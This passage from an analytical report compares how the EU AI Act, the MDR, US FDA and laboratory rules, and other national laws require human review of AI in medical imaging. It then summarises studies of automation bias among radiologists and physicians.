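The Act does require people to review the output of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match a face on camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), the oversight measures must ensure that the deployer acts on a match only after at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12(3) requires the system to be able to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which input produced the match, and who verified the result. The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

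Neither provision has an equivalent for medical devices. If they applied to the chest X-ray, two radiologists would have to separately confirm each "normal" mark before a doctor could rely on it to send the patient home, and the log would have to name both radiologists.

Such a rule would specify who must do what much more clearly than Article 14(4) does, because it would require identified people to verify the result, whereas Article 14(4) requires only that somebody be able to. It would not show how carefully either radiologist had looked, since both could simply click "confirm". Cost may explain the difference between the rules, because two readers for every film would cancel out the saving that hospitals expect from the software. The size of the possible harm does not explain it, because a missed tumour can be fatal.

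### What the MDR requires

The MDR and the IVDR are the main source of rules for manufacturers until the high-risk duties apply, and remain so afterwards for devices outside those duties. Several of the general safety requirements in Annex I of the MDR are relevant to human review. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use error, taking into account the device's ergonomics, the place of use, and the knowledge and training of the intended users. They must make software reliable and limit the consequences of a single fault. Their instructions must disclose residual risks and any special training users need.

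Lawyers and regulators describe these provisions differently. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* states that the MDR contains no human oversight requirement. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, writes that the AI Act and the device regulations both impose obligations on transparency and human oversight. But the device-law duties it then names concern clear information, traceability and safe use, so the two sources disagree less than they seem to. According to MDCG, the MDR and IVDR address the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address those specific to AI.

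The provision on faults fits the problem poorly. Software that marks a film with a faint nodule as normal may not be faulty, because a product with a known error rate is expected to make some errors. The provision on use error fits better, because a radiologist who accepts the software's result without reading the film, when the instructions require a reading, is using the device wrongly, and the manufacturer has to reduce the risk of that.

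The MDR can therefore cover over-reliance, but only as a hazard for the manufacturer to design against. It does not expressly require that anyone be able to override the output, or that the hospital appoint an overseer. The evidence of compliance is the manufacturer's risk files, instructions and records of usability engineering, which means designing a device around its users and testing it with them. Hogan Lovells, summarising the joint EU guidance, notes that the device regulations and the AI Act both require documentation of that process. A manufacturer with a good usability file has therefore already done some of the work needed to comply with Article 14.

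### What it takes to "remain aware" of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They ask what a provider must do to enable someone to "remain aware" of a psychological tendency, and whether anyone could enforce such a duty.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, but they see a considerable risk that providers will do no more, since this would be the easiest way to comply. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they think this requirement is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the warning made any difference. They conclude that providers should have to take measures that make over-reliance less likely. They draw examples from proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts, including on-screen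 reminders, a slower pace, and a record of decisions that might reveal bias over time.

The duty also does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the hospital controls the workload, the training and how far reviewers must answer for their decisions, all of which can affect the bias. Yet Article 26 does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that hospitals would also have to enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. They present this as a plausible interpretation, not settled law. It would matter a good deal in radiology, because a software company cannot reduce the number of scans a hospital's radiologists have to read.

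To fine a provider under this interpretation, an authority would have to prove something about a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could serve as evidence that the awareness measures failed. But a single decision rarely demonstrates a bias, and recreating the reading room as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect the parties to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the provider told the reviewers and check time stamps for signs of inattention. The time stamps would be available only if the system recorded when the reviewer acted, which Article 12 does not clearly require.

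The authority would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of recruitment software, where the provider and the employer may define fairness differently. Radiology is easier in principle, because a biopsy or a later scan can often settle whether the patient had a tumour. However, patients whose films two readers considered normal often have no such test unless they later become ill.

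Automation bias in reviewers also does not prove that they are unaware of it. A radiologist may know about the bias and still be subject to it, just as people can know about an optical illusion and still see it. A provider whose reviewers kept missing errors could reply, perhaps correctly, that it had enabled them to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act on related grounds. Some measures that reduce the bias, such as a lighter workload, do not make anyone more aware of it, so a duty confined to awareness leaves them out.

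A duty to prevent over-reliance could also lead reviewers to trust the system too little. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers might design their systems to make reviewers doubt correct outputs, since Article 14 mentions only the danger of over-reliance. Hospitals and patients would then bear the consequences of the wrong rejections, which in the X-ray example would be needless CT scans.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the harmonised standards, which are still in draft, should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally hospitals, would have to keep up with that research. This is sensible, and it would stop a manufacturer from relying on a warning that studies had shown to be useless. But it would not give an inspector a fixed test because, as they acknowledge, the research on causes and remedies is unsettled.

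### Is a radiologist who reads every film an overseer?

One recent definition of a human overseer would exclude many radiologists. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", without whom the process cannot produce a decision, from people "on the loop", who can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. It defines a human overseer as someone on the loop who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor the system and intervene in order to reduce its risks substantially.

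Under this scheme, a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate, so a radiologist who must sign every report is not an overseer in that capacity, however carefully they read. That seems odd, because the radiologist can reject the output in a particular case, as Article 14(4)(d) describes.

Much of the oddity disappears once one specifies the process, and Baum and Laux accept that their classification depends on this. If the process is producing the software's mark, the mark appears whether or not the radiologist is at work, so a radiologist who overrides it is acting as a switch. If the process is producing a signed report, the same radiologist reading the same film is a gate, because no report leaves the department without the radiologist.

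The Singapore clinic is a harder case, because the treating doctor could send a patient home before the radiologist had reported the film, so the radiologist was not a gate for that decision. But Baum and Laux describe delayed review as a way of changing the system's future behaviour, whereas calling a patient back corrects one person's care after the event. Recall is an ordinary safeguard in medicine, but it has no obvious place in their categories.

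The taxonomy works best for software that reports normal films by itself. Someone who reads a sample of those films and can withdraw the software is "on the loop" as Baum and Laux intend the term.

Article 26 probably does not bar a hospital's reporting radiologists from being its overseers. Nothing in Article 14 or 26 requires the overseer to stand outside the workflow. Baum and Laux say that they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles.

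Their worry about combining the roles is nevertheless reasonable. A radiologist with a long list to clear has a reason to trust the software, and will find it hard to tell from individual films that its performance has slipped. Baum and Laux recommend several layers of oversight, in which the front-line clinician handles single cases while other people review patterns across many cases and check compliance with the rules. They also suggest designing systems to show where the clinician's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

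*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* proposes a similar arrangement from a clinical perspective. It notes that human oversight can mean verifying outputs or ensuring that the system works properly, and divides the work accordingly. Radiologists would check samples, scanner operators would watch image quality, and urologists and pathologists would report cases where their findings conflicted with the software's.

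The Act's text fits this division of labour. Rejecting one output under Article 14(4)(d) requires knowledge of one patient, but deciding to suspend the system under Article 26(5) will usually require knowledge of many. An inspector would therefore do well to ask the hospital who checks individual outputs and who monitors how the software and its reviewers perform over time. If one overworked person does both, the hospital may still comply with Article 26(2), but its oversight is weak.

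### Whether "effectively" already means proof of results

On an ambitious reading, the AI Act contains a performance requirement. Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*, and Article 14(2) ties oversight to an outcome, fewer or smaller risks. A reviewer who never catches an error prevents no harm. Article 16 also obliges the provider to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so the authority could ask for evidence that review catches errors. Laux and Ruschemeier's argument about awareness supports this reading, since they treat effectiveness as the legal standard for all of Article 14.

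In data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice has also looked beyond a person's formal role. The SCHUFA case concerned credit scores and the rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the court asked whether the automated score had been decisive for the final decision, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Article 14 belongs to a different law, but a court that approached it the same way would require more than a person's signature.

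Both the text and its legislative history weaken this reading. The provider has to make effective oversight possible, and Article 14(4) spells this out by listing what reviewers must be enabled to do. Griesel and Matschak report that Parliament wanted deployers to implement oversight in accordance with Article 14, as far as they controlled the system, and to ensure that overseers had the resources for effective supervision. The negotiators did not accept this, and "effective" does not appear in the final Article 26(2). Legislators also did not adopt an idea from the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, under which some outputs would take effect only after a person had reviewed and validated them.

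Other provisions of the Act support the same reading, because they show that legislators spelled out verification and measurement when they wanted them. Article 14(5) requires people to verify an output, and Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used. The Act does not similarly require anyone to declare how accurate clinicians are when they work with the system. Even a court that wanted proof of results would have to decide what result was good enough, and Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

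A more modest reading avoids these objections. Whether people can effectively oversee a device is a question of fact, and a provider may be wrong about it. If trained radiologists working at a normal pace hardly ever caught the software's errors in a realistic test, the provider could not credibly claim that people can oversee it effectively, whatever controls the interface offers. A notified body could reasonably ask for the results of such a test as evidence about the design.

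That is still not a performance requirement, because the Act sets no detection rate for the test to reach. A good result before sale is also weak evidence of how well the radiologists at a particular hospital will perform two years later. For the hospital, the text supports only a capability requirement.

The table classifies each clause on this reading. "Supporting" marks duties that produce or preserve records without themselves requiring any review.

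| Clause | Who is bound | What evidence it leaves | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1)–(3): effective, commensurate oversight | Provider | Technical documentation, including the reasons for the chosen measures | Capability; test results may help to prove it |
| Article 14(4): five things to enable | Provider | The interface, warnings and user tests | Capability |
| Article 14(5), with 12(3): biometric identification only | Provider, through measures that restrain the deployer | A log that names the people who verified the match | Presence and capability, plus an act of verification |
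| Article 13: instructions | Provider | The instructions for use | Capability |
| Article 12: logs | Provider | Records of system events; reviewers' actions only if the provider includes them | Supporting |
| Article 26(1): following the instructions | Hospital | Local procedures to compare with the instructions | Depends on what the provider wrote |
| Article 26(2): suitable overseers | Hospital | Names, training records, written authority | Capability |
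| Article 26(5): monitoring the system | Hospital | Monitoring records, notices to the provider and authority | Supporting; concerns the software, not the reviewer |
| Article 26(6): keeping logs | Hospital | Logs for at least six months | Supporting |
| Article 4: AI literacy | Provider and hospital | Course materials and attendance lists | Capability, with no guaranteed level |
| MDR, Annex I: use error, software safety, information | Manufacturer | Risk and usability files, instructions | Capability, as part of product safety |

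## What the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries require

Under American law, software may fall outside device regulation if a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations, and nobody has to show that clinicians do check. Software that analyses X-rays cannot use this exemption, and its manufacturer may have to show how well clinicians perform with it. Britain, Canada and South Korea rely on broader principles and duties. Actual figures on how much a person may read, and how well, come from two older American rules on cervical smears and mammograms.

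### When a chance to review takes software out of device law

Congress created the exemption in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. As it stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
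2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The chest X-ray software fails the first condition regardless of what its radiologists do. A program that starts from the radiologist's finished report can meet it. In an example from the FDA, such a program uses a patient's age and sex and a report of low bone density and small fractures to list options such as repeat bone scans, exercise or a specialist referral.

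The fourth condition concerns the software's purpose and what it makes possible. If a doctor accepts the first option on every list for a year and never opens the supporting information, the software keeps its exemption because its purpose has not changed. The doctor has not broken the statute either, because it places no duty on doctors.

The health secretary can withdraw the exemption and bring a program back under device law if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first publish a proposal and allow at least 30 days for comment. Here again, the factors to consider include whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation, but not whether professionals take that opportunity.

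This is a capability requirement, like most of the AI Act's duties. In Europe, however, a manufacturer must make oversight possible because its product is regulated, whereas in the United States making oversight possible can exempt the product from regulation. A developer who believes that its program qualifies for the exemption files no application, so the developer is the first to judge whether doctors can review the basis for the program's recommendations.

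### What counts as a chance to review

The FDA published its current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways. It recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, identify the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. That explanation should cover the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also show the doctor what is known and unknown about the patient, such as a missing laboratory value.

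These are sensible things to give a doctor, but the guidance calls for little evidence that doctors can use them. Developers may need to perform usability testing only "in some cases", so a developer could rely on the exemption without having watched any doctor try to work out why the program recommended something.

The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Several of the FDA's examples pair two programs. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a webinar by two FDA officials, identifies the conditions that the second program in each pair fails.

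| The FDA does not intend to enforce device law | The FDA regulates the program as a device | Condition failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from ordinary clinical data | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Fourth: no time to review |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Fourth: no time to review |
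| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from the radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings | First: analyses an image |

The left-hand column exists because of a concession in the 2026 guidance. The FDA reads the third condition as covering software that offers options, so a program that gives a single answer fails it. But the agency now says it does not intend to enforce device law where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This is convenient for developers, but it removes a small obstacle to careless approval, because a doctor who would have to choose from a list can accept a single answer with one click. Several of the guidance's examples say that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output. These statements describe the intended use, and the guidance does not require a record that the professional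 did so.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, finds the FDA's approach to urgent decisions broadly unchanged. The agency moved the point about time from the third condition to the fourth, but still has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. It only gives examples, in which a prediction for the next 24 hours is too urgent but a prediction of death within 90 days of a lung transplant is not.

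The FDA argues in its guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when the user cannot consider other information. This supports excluding urgent uses, but it does not show that a doctor with more time will review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also judges available time by the product's intended use, so a program's status does not change if a clinic books a patient every ten minutes. In the guidance's example of a program for kidney failure, the developer can count on a doctor who "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the underlying guidelines.

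### Evidence the FDA wants from regulated AI devices

Software that reads X-rays is still covered by device law, so the FDA can ask how people perform with it. Its 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, describes a validation test in which representative users carry out critical tasks under realistic conditions. A critical task is one where a mistake could cause serious harm. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. For the chest X-ray software, such a test could show that radiologists overlook the button for rejecting a mark, or misread "normal" as "no disease".

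For some products, the FDA requires evidence of more than usability. Its rule on software that characterises lesions suspicious of cancer, 21 CFR 892.2060, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population. Manufacturers usually do this with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. This performance requirement covers the clinician and the software together, but the manufacturer has to meet it only once, in a study before sale. Article 14 of the AI Act has no equivalent requirement. The FDA rule also requires labelling that describes the intended reading protocol, the training users need, and the situations in which the device may fail. Software that only sorts a worklist falls under a different rule, which requires proof of effective triage.

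FDA's more general advice on AI was still a draft in July 2026, marked as not for implementation. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit about AI devices over their whole life. It includes an appendix on usability evaluation and a sample "model card", a short standard summary of what a model does, how its developer tested it and where it is weak. The final version is on the B-list of FDA's planned guidance, which covers documents that the agency intends to publish if resources permit. The same list includes final guidance on the human factors information that manufacturers should submit, which is also still a draft. Inspectors cannot hold manufacturers to either draft, though manufacturers can choose to follow them.

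### The clinician and the software as a team

Regulators in several countries support assessing the software and its user together, not only the software. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and devices, jointly published ten guiding principles of good machine learning practice. The seventh covers models with a human in the loop. It focuses on the performance of the "Human-AI team" rather than the model in isolation, and includes human factors and whether people can interpret the output. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national authorities align their rules, issued its own version in January 2025, which kept the focus on the team and added the environment in which it will work.

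A manufacturer that took this seriously would report how many wrong "normal" marks the software produces and how many of them radiologists catch when they work with it. But the principles are voluntary and set no figure. Regulators use them mainly as a reference. The FDA cites them among its recent efforts in its draft on AI devices, and Health Canada, in its 2025 guidance on machine learning devices, asks manufacturers to explain how they apply good machine learning practice.

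The FDA's January 2024 authorisation of an AI system for cervical smears shows why the emphasis on the team is right. The system scans the smears and picks out suspicious cells for a laboratory worker to examine. The agency's summary, reproduced as Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024), describes a study with 1,994 slides at four laboratories, each with three cytologists and three pathologists. They read every slide on glass, then with an older imaging system, then with the AI, with at least 14 days between readings. Three independent teams of experts established the reference diagnosis.

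| Severe precancerous lesions and cancers | Detected on glass | Detected with the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| All four laboratories | 74.0% | 81.5% |
| Laboratory 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Laboratory 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| Laboratory 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% |
| Laboratory 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% |

On average, the AI system helped readers find more of the severe lesions, but it also led to more false alarms. Specificity, the share of slides without such lesions that readers correctly placed below that level, fell from 97.2% to 94.8%. At the second laboratory, whose readers had been the best on glass, detection fell by ten percentage points. These readers may have trusted the gallery of selected cells too much, or they may have read worse from a screen than through a microscope. The cause can't be determined from the study because the system introduced both changes at once. The fixed order also meant that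 readers had some familiarity with the slides by the time they used the AI. This may have inflated the average improvement, but it hardly explains a decline. A hospital that knew only the average would have expected detection to improve, and would have needed its own figures to discover a decline.

The summary also states that users "must always review the entire gallery" before giving an interpretation. Few AI products have an instruction this clear. The gallery has five rows of six main images, so it is clear exactly what a reader has to look at. If the diagnosis remains uncertain, someone has to examine the glass slide under a microscope.

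### Britain's reform and South Korea's new law

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which originally implemented older European directives and have no specific provision on human oversight of AI. Amendments in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to collect and assess more information about devices in use. That information may reveal software that misses tumours, but the amendments do not require hospitals to measure how well radiologists check the software.

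The MHRA is working on AI-specific rules. In September 2025 it launched a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission has sought evidence on how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare organisations and professionals. That division matters more for oversight than the wording of any product rule, because a reform that addressed only manufacturers would leave Britain without an equivalent to Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires hospitals to appoint competent overseers.

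South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and classifies AI in medical devices as "high-impact". The duties of operators of high-impact AI include managing risks, protecting users, keeping documents, and providing for people to manage and supervise the system. The Act sets no standard for how often a supervisor should catch errors. These duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it. That includes software companies, but it is unclear whether a hospital that bought the product is an operator or only a user, and so how far the supervision duty applies in the reading room. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so in December 2026 the duty is in force but not yet backed by fines.

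### A Texas statute that orders clinicians to review

Texas goes further than these countries in one respect, by requiring the clinician to do the review. Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they are using AI. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties, starting at $5,000 for a negligent violation.

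The statute specifies who must act and what they must do, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not do for medical devices. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report without reading it has therefore broken a rule, not just fallen short of what a capable overseer could have done. The phrase "records created with AI" fits a draft report well, but it less clearly covers a "normal" mark in a worklist.

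The bigger difficulty is proving whether the review happened. The statute sets no minimum time or detection rate, and it does not require a log of what the radiologist opened. Standards for medical records mostly cover accuracy and completeness, so a correct report can meet them even if no one read it. An investigator would probably have to start with a report so wrong that no one who read it could have signed it. The clearest review requirement in any of these laws therefore leaves little evidence beyond a name and a time, much as a presence requirement does.

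### Putting numbers on the reading of cervical smears

American rules for cervical smears are far more exact, although they were written with tired people in mind, not AI. A smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells from the cervix. A laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches thousands of cells for a few abnormal ones, a task much like looking for a faint nodule on an X-ray marked normal. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* traces the limits on screening to 1987 press reports about "Pap mills", laboratories that rushed slides through. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

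The current regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, limits each person to examining 100 slides in 24 hours across all laboratories. Anyone who examines 100 slides must spread them over at least eight hours, and someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. A technical supervisor must set a limit for each person based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months. The laboratory must record how many slides each person examined and how many hours they spent examining them.

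Laboratories must also look for errors. Before a laboratory reports results, a supervisor or experienced colleague must re-examine slides from at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists judged negative. The sample must be random but include women at higher risk of cervical cancer. If a patient has a severe lesion or cancer, the laboratory must retrieve and re-examine her available negative slides from the previous five years. It must also compare severe findings with tissue samples, and compare each reader's case reviews with the laboratory's overall figures.

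Inspectors can enforce this limit from documents. The government instructs them to ask which records show that no one exceeded 100 slides or finished them in less than eight hours. Inspectors have cited laboratories for not reducing the limit for shorter shifts or not recording slides and hours.

### How to count a slide when a machine chooses where to look

The 100-slide limit was based on a person searching the whole slide. From 2003 the FDA approved imaging systems that search the slide before a person does. Faison (2012) explained to a federal advisory committee that the ThinPrep system selects 22 small areas of the slide, called fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to examine. If the specimen is adequate and the cytotechnologist finds nothing abnormal in these fields, the slide is classed as negative. Otherwise the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide. FDA labelling for a version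 of the system requires a person to look at the selected fields of every slide that the machine screens.

At first the two approved systems had limits of their own, 200 slides a day for one and 170 for the other, according to CAP Today. Laboratories counted in different ways, so in July 2010 the FDA issued a common method. In FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, a slide on which a person views only the selected fields counts as half a slide, a full examination counts as one, and a slide that needs both counts as one and a half. The total may not exceed 100. One of the agency's worked examples comes to 80:

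| Work done in one day | Slides | Weight | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smears from other parts of the body | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Small-area preparations from other parts of the body | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cervical slides, selected fields only | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Cervical slides, selected fields and then the whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Cervical slides re-examined by hand for quality control | 5 | 1 | 5 |
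| Total | 100 | | 80 |

If a person views the machine-selected fields on every cervical slide and then fully examines a share *p* of the slides, the average weight per slide is 0.5 + *p*, and the daily maximum is 100 / (0.5 + *p*) slides. With no full examinations, a person may screen 200 slides a day. The maximum falls to about 143 if one slide in five needs full examination, and to 100 if one in two does, at which point using the machine no longer raises the limit. The formula therefore allows extra slides only when the machine reduces the searching a person has to do.

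The weights also imply an average time per slide. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), an FDA presentation, divides a 480-minute day by 100 slides to get 4.8 minutes for each full examination, or 2.4 minutes for the selected fields. That is about six and a half seconds for each of the 22 fields, including breaks and the time to change slides.

These figures have not been shown to be safe limits. Gutierrez says the 100-slide cap is based on expert consensus, and the studies that supported the imaging systems recorded hours and totals without timing individual slides. A later government study timed 102 cytotechnologists. For full examinations, the median time was roughly consistent with 100 slides a day, but slower readers might need a lower limit. Another article in CAP Today argues that the limits for machine-assisted screening are certainly too high for most people, and that faster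 screening cancels out the sensitivity gained from the machine.

Gutierrez proposed personal weights instead, which the imaging system would calculate from each reader's work over perhaps the previous two to four weeks. These would fit individual readers better, but a reader who hurried would appear efficient and be allowed to read more. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from the timing study. This would limit the problem but not solve it, because skilled and careless readers can't be distinguished by speed alone.

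### Testing each reader every year

Speed limits are only half of the American scheme. Under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, everyone who examines cervical smears must take a test each year with ten slides, in at most two hours, and score at least 90%. The consequences of failure are fixed in advance:

- After a first failure, the person takes another ten-slide test within 45 days of the laboratory's learning the result.
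- After a second, the laboratory must provide training and have someone re-examine every cervical slide the person reads, until the person passes a test with 20 slides.
- After a third, the person must stop reading these slides at once, complete at least 35 hours of formal education and pass another 20-slide test.

A laboratory that does not carry this out can lose the right to do such testing, along with federal payments for it.

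Ten slides are too few to measure a reader's accuracy precisely. If the official scoring is simplified so that each slide is either right or wrong, a reader with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 74% chance of getting at least nine right, so about one in four of these readers would fail the first test. A reader with a true accuracy of 80% would pass it about 38% of the time. The full sequence of tests distinguishes between the two readers better. On the same assumptions, the 80% reader would reach the stop-work stage in about 31% of years and the 90% reader in about 2%. The tests are still a crude measure, but they are a full performance requirement, with a named person, a score, a record and a sanction.

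### Auditing mammograms by physician

For mammograms, regulators track outcomes instead of limiting how many a physician may read per day. Under 21 CFR 900.12, a physician who interprets mammograms must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months to keep in practice. Each facility must also run an audit at least once a year that follows up positive mammograms, compares the physician's interpretation with the pathology results, and analyses the figures for the facility and for each physician. A designated physician must review the results, inform the other physicians of theirs, and document any follow-up.

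Since September 2024 facilities must include three measures in the audit. The *recall rate* is the share of screened women whom the physician calls back for more tests. The *cancer detection rate* is the number of cancers found per thousand screening examinations. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive readings that turn out to be cancer. The rule sets no required level for any of these measures, so a physician with a poor detection rate does not violate it.

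The audit is weakest at detecting missed cancers. Facilities have to trace positive results, but they review a negative mammogram only if they learn that the woman later had cancer. If she was diagnosed at another hospital, they may never find out. An audit like this would miss a false "normal" mark on a chest X-ray in the same way.

AI complicates the audit further because the figures reflect the combined performance of the physician and the software. A physician who accepted every output of an excellent program would have excellent results. One who examined each image carefully and often disagreed with the program might have worse or better results, and the audit could not show how much each contributed. The audit can still protect patients by exposing bad results, whether the physician or the software caused them.

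### How far these rules could govern the review of AI

It therefore seems possible to regulate the quality of human reading. The American government limits how much people read, samples their work and examines them, and laboratories have worked under such rules since the 1990s. A similar scheme for AI would not need new legal ideas. The cytology regulation already requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for automated and semi-automated screening devices, so an instruction to look at the whole gallery is legally binding on the laboratory.

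The rules are less likely to reveal careless approval. Readers know when they are taking the yearly test, and may read its ten slides far more attentively than the ninetieth slide on an ordinary afternoon. The rule does not require the test to include slides on which an imaging system has chosen the wrong fields, so a reader could pass every year without having caught a machine's mistake. A record of 95 slides in eight hours also does not show how many of them were examined carefully.

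Rescreening is closer to real work, but it can show less when errors are rare. In the British trial by Storey and colleagues, a random 10% of the films that the software marked normal would have contained only about three clinically significant misses. Finding them before the reports went out could matter a great deal to those patients, but three cases shared among the radiologists at five hospital sites could not show which radiologists review carefully.

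Compliance with the rules also doesn't prove that they improved detection, or that the same numbers would suit another task. The right number of chest X-rays can't be worked out from a cap of 100 slides, because some films are quick to read and others are very hard, and comparing a film with last year's image takes time. Test sets for chest X-rays would also be harder to build. Cytologists classify cervical cells using a shared set of categories, and can often compare severe findings with tissue. Without an agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, anyone writing a ten-film test would first have to decide which films a radiologist should call normal.

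## How reviewers fail to review, and how large the effect is

A qualified clinician can see a device's output, know how to reject it, and still accept its mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, because researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count who notices. In the worst result, the share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In the mildest, a false mark made no difference to very experienced readers. Large screening programmes have nevertheless found more cancers with AI than without it.

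A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output, by searching less when the device reports nothing, by losing skill through long use of the device, or by ignoring correct output. Each failure shows up differently in a hospital's results, and a remedy for one may make another worse.

### Accepting a wrong output

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Next to each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, although the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

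| Radiologists | Right answers when the suggestion was right | Right answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the 12 cases wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, an error that leads to needless tests and biopsies.

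The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done alone. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline in a simulated study of 223 health professionals.

Experience protected readers better in a test with brain scans than it did in mammography. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The figures were 18 and 14 for moderately experienced readers,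 and 19 both times for very experienced readers. The groups are tiny, but the difference from mammography has a plausible explanation. A reader can check a mark on an artery by looking at that artery, whereas checking a BI-RADS category means judging the whole image again.

Advice from a language model is harder still to check, since it can cover the entire diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Blinded graders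 scored the diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for physicians with unchanged advice and 73.3% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was voluntary and that about 70% of the physicians did so. The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it averages over all six cases. If there was no difference on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

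The evidence from pathology is more limited. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions an experiment in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

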